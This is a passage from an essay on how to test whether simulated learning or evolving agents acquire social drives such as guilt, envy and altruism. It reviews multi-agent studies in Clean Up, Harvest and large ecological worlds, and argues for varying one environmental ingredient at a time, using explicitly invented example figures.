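Guilt worked well in Clean Up, where two members of each guilty group consistently did a lot of cleaning. It helped only slightly in Harvest. Envy didn't help in Clean Up, but a single envious agent could make a Harvest group sustainable by fining the others for eating too fast. The others had no social drive and held back only to avoid the fines, so a measure of the group's total restraint would mostly reflect a payoff.

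Comparing agents with and without the extra reward shows that the reward mattered, but not why. In another control, Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt or envy, and its benefit disappeared. They conclude that the reward works partly by giving agents an early signal of long-term consequences that they would otherwise struggle to learn. If so, some of the cooperation in Clean Up may have come from agents learning what benefited them, especially since no agent can eat unless some agents clean.

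Their best test of the drive itself is in the paper's supplement. Two agents sit in separate rooms, and all the apples are in one of them. The agent with the apples can press a button that sends whatever it hasn't eaten to the other room. Guilty agents pressed it significantly more often than selfish ones, even though doing so could only reduce their own payoff. In another version, envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer agent's apples, though they gained nothing by it. These games compare agents with and without the drive when acting on it can't increase an agent's own payoff, as the first control requires.

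They don't show that the guilty agents cared about their partners. With β = 0.05, giving away an apple in a single exchange loses the agent 1 point and closes the gap by 2, which reduces guilt by only 0.1 points. The running record makes guilt much stronger because an apple goes on counting after the agent has eaten it. If the record kept 97.5% of its value at each step and γ were 0.99, eating an apple while ahead would bring 1 point and about 1.4 points of guilt, so the agent would do better to leave the apple uneaten. A second button that destroyed the agent's own apples would test whether it cared about its partner. A guilty agent might press it to get rid of its advantage, but an agent that cared about its partner would have no reason to.

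Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, let the social reward evolve. Each agent learned during its life, while a tiny separate network turned all the players' recent rewards into an extra reward. Evolution slowly altered this reward network. The researchers varied how they grouped the agents and who shared a reward network:

| | No reward network | A separate one for each agent | The same one for the whole group |
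|---|---|---|---|
| Groups chosen at random | Poor | No better in Clean Up, somewhat better in Harvest | Good |
| Cooperators grouped together | Poor | Good | Not tested |

Wang and colleagues found that grouping cooperators together achieved nothing without a social reward, and that separate social rewards achieved little without the grouping. They could show this only because they varied both.

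The result in the right-hand column is harder to interpret because the experiment changed two things at once. All five players had the same social reward, and evolution selected the reward networks by the whole group's score instead of one agent's. The experiment can't show which change mattered. Testing separate reward networks selected by the group's score, or a shared network selected by individual scores, would have helped to distinguish their effects. Selection by the group's score is a kind of team reward that acts over generations, so it may explain where the drive came from. Finding out whether the resulting agents would help others even when it left them worse off would still require a test like the apple button.

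### What a thin world hides

A drive can pass a test simply because nothing in the simulated world works against it. Guilt kept the river clean only when a large proportion of the group felt it, and Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable". If they had tested only groups in which everyone felt guilt, they might have concluded that guilt was enough. Adding selfish rivals, strangers or more tempting ways to spend time would make the test fairer.

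A drive can also appear to work because the simulator has done the difficult part. When Wang and colleagues grouped cooperators together in Clean Up, the software ranked agents by how many steps each had spent cleaning in its last game, so no agent had to work out whom to trust. With random groups, separate social rewards made no difference in that game. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that agents in such games can't normally observe honest signals of cooperativeness. Taylor-Davies and colleagues checked for a similar problem by removing the label that identified an agent's own offspring.

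A promising drive may also fail because the learner lacks an input it needs, like the songbird without a tutor. A missing input can also affect behaviour that has no social drive behind it, as in a large study of evolving agents.

### Compasses and larger worlds

Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) studied agents that, like those of Taylor-Davies and colleagues, evolve without reward or learning. Their paper, *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, is the work at Harvard's Kempner Institute that John described. The largest populations exceeded 60,000 agents.

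The agents need water, energy and biomass, a material they must collect to reproduce. In a world called Beach, many agents wander inland, can't find their way back to the water, and die, leaving their biomass on the sand. The water gradually runs short of biomass and the population shrinks. Agents can solve this by walking inland, eating the biomass and returning to the water, and this behavior evolves much more easily when they have a compass that shows which way they are facing. The researchers call the behavior mining and count it as having emerged if the loose biomass on land falls by at least 10% from its peak.

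Each row of the table covers four runs with a compass and four without, lasting up to 2 million steps.

| Width of the square world | Mining, with compass | Extinct, with compass | Mining, no compass | Extinct, no compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 512 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

A researcher who tested only agents without a compass in small worlds would probably conclude that evolution couldn't produce mining. Four runs are too few to tell 4 successes from 2 with any confidence, but 192 runs at widths of 128 and 512 support the same conclusions. A compass increased the rate at which mining emerged about 35-fold, and the larger world increased it about sixfold.

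A large world offers something that a collection of small, separate ones with the same total area doesn't, so the effect of size isn't just due to having more chances for something to work. Bejjani and colleagues compared 4 runs at width 512 with 16 at 256 and 64 at 128, keeping the total area and starting population the same. With a compass, mining emerged in every run at 512 and in 15 of 16 at 256, but it was unreliable at 128, where many populations died out. The researchers suggest that a large world supports a bigger population and preserves more variety, since a successful mutant takes longer to spread across it.

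They also changed other features of the simulation one at a time:

| What they changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Starting population, from 128 to 8,192 on the same map | Little difference, because populations soon reached a similar size |
| Initial supply of biomass | More biomass supported larger populations, which mined more reliably |
| Size of mutations | Mining was common over a middle range, while very small or very large mutations led to extinction |
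| Field of vision | A view of 3 by 3 squares was little better than blindness, and 9 by 9 was about as good as 7 by 7 |
| Damage from an attack, cut by half | Agents attacked less often and populations grew |

The larger worlds were probably better because they had enough food to support more agents, and evidently not because they started with more. The agents became more peaceful without any social drive because attacking had become less useful, so fewer attacks are not necessarily a sign of kindness.

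Some ingredients also affect one another. In the world of width 256, all the populations with the smallest networks died out, and so did half of those with the largest. At width 512, both kinds mined consistently. A researcher who tested only the smaller world would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both network sizes.

None of this shows how large a social world needs to be. The agents have no memory and never learn, and the behaviours measured don't include helping.

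### Virtual animals as scientific models

Aaron Walsman, who led the Kempner study, hopes that simulated evolution will eventually produce what John calls "virtual lab rats", which scientists could study to understand intelligence. His more modest immediate aim is to find out what agents and their surroundings must have for a behaviour to appear.

Kugele and colleagues, whose pocket-watch example shows why similar behaviour isn't enough, would accept the modest aim more readily than any claim about people. They point out that even animals, which share an evolutionary history with us, are often poor models of people. Fewer than 8% of promising cancer treatments developed in animals have succeeded in people. Virtual humans don't have that shared history to justify a comparison.

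Kugele and colleagues say that to generalise from virtual humans to real ones, researchers must show that the two are alike enough in five respects: the mechanisms by which they choose actions, their environments and bodily experience, their evolutionary and personal histories, their societies and cultures, and their institutions. Since nobody can simulate the whole world, researchers must justify everything they leave out.

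One of their examples shows how a missing ingredient could affect a test of helping. In experiments in the 1960s, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley found that each person is less likely to help when others are present, because responsibility tends to spread across the group. A world with only two agents can't show this effect. A learner that always rescued its only companion might stand by in a crowd, so the experimenter should vary the number of bystanders.

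The objection is weaker when the aim is to test a drive for an AI rather than to explain human behaviour. If the eventual AI uses the same drive and learning algorithm as the simulated learner, the two at least start with the same mechanisms. But their experiences will differ, and they may develop different mechanisms. The simulated partners also have to resemble people in the ways the drive depends on. For example, a drive that responds to crying needs partners whose crying has roughly the same causes as human crying.

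### Changing one ingredient at a time

Researchers can't simulate everything, but they can find out how much a conclusion depends on what they included. They should start from one world, list its ingredients, and measure how much the drive increases helping when the learner has to give something up to help. They then add or remove one ingredient, raise new learners with and without the drive, and measure the increase again. The figures below are invented.

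| World | Learners that help, drive off | Learners that help, drive on | Effect of the drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting world: one familiar partner, hunger shown as a number | 10% | 45% | 35 points |
| Hunger hidden | 10% | 12% | 2 points |
| Hunger shown only in the partner's face | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| A rival also wants the food | 5% | 35% | 30 points |
| Partner is a stranger | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
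| Partner can return the favour | 70% | 75% | 5 points |

Helping is most common in the last row, where the drive has almost no effect. A report that gave only the share of learners that helped would make the drive look most effective there.

Adding or removing an ingredient can change more than the designer intended. For example, deleting the signal that shows a partner's hunger also gives the learner's network fewer inputs. It is better to shuffle the signal in time, so that the learner receives the same numbers but they no longer match the partner's hunger. A new rival may eat so much that the learner has too little left to help, which a run with a scripted helper would reveal.

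An experimenter also needs more learners to compare two effects than to detect one. Showing that an effect of 35 points had disappeared would take about 34 learners in each of the four groups, and showing that it had halved would take about 160 in each. With smaller groups, the drive's effect may be statistically significant in one world and not in the other purely by chance.

Single pairs of runs are even less reliable. Bejjani and colleagues found that repeating a run with the same random seed often gave a different result, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order and rounding errors build up. Two untreated copies of a saved childhood may therefore diverge even if the saved file is complete and both copies get the same random numbers.

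Testing ten ingredients one at a time takes 11 worlds, including the starting one, while testing every combination would take 1,024. A reasonable compromise is to change each ingredient separately, then test the pairs most likely to affect each other, such as a thinner signal and a larger crowd.

The experimenter should name the tested ingredients in the final claim. The invented figures show that the drive made learners more likely to feed a familiar partner when they could see it was hungry, even if this left them worse off, and that most of this effect remained after a rival arrived. But the drive had very little effect on how learners treated strangers, so it would be unfair to say that it made them care about others. If the experimenter never varied the length of childhood or the number of bystanders, the claim should include the fixed value of each.
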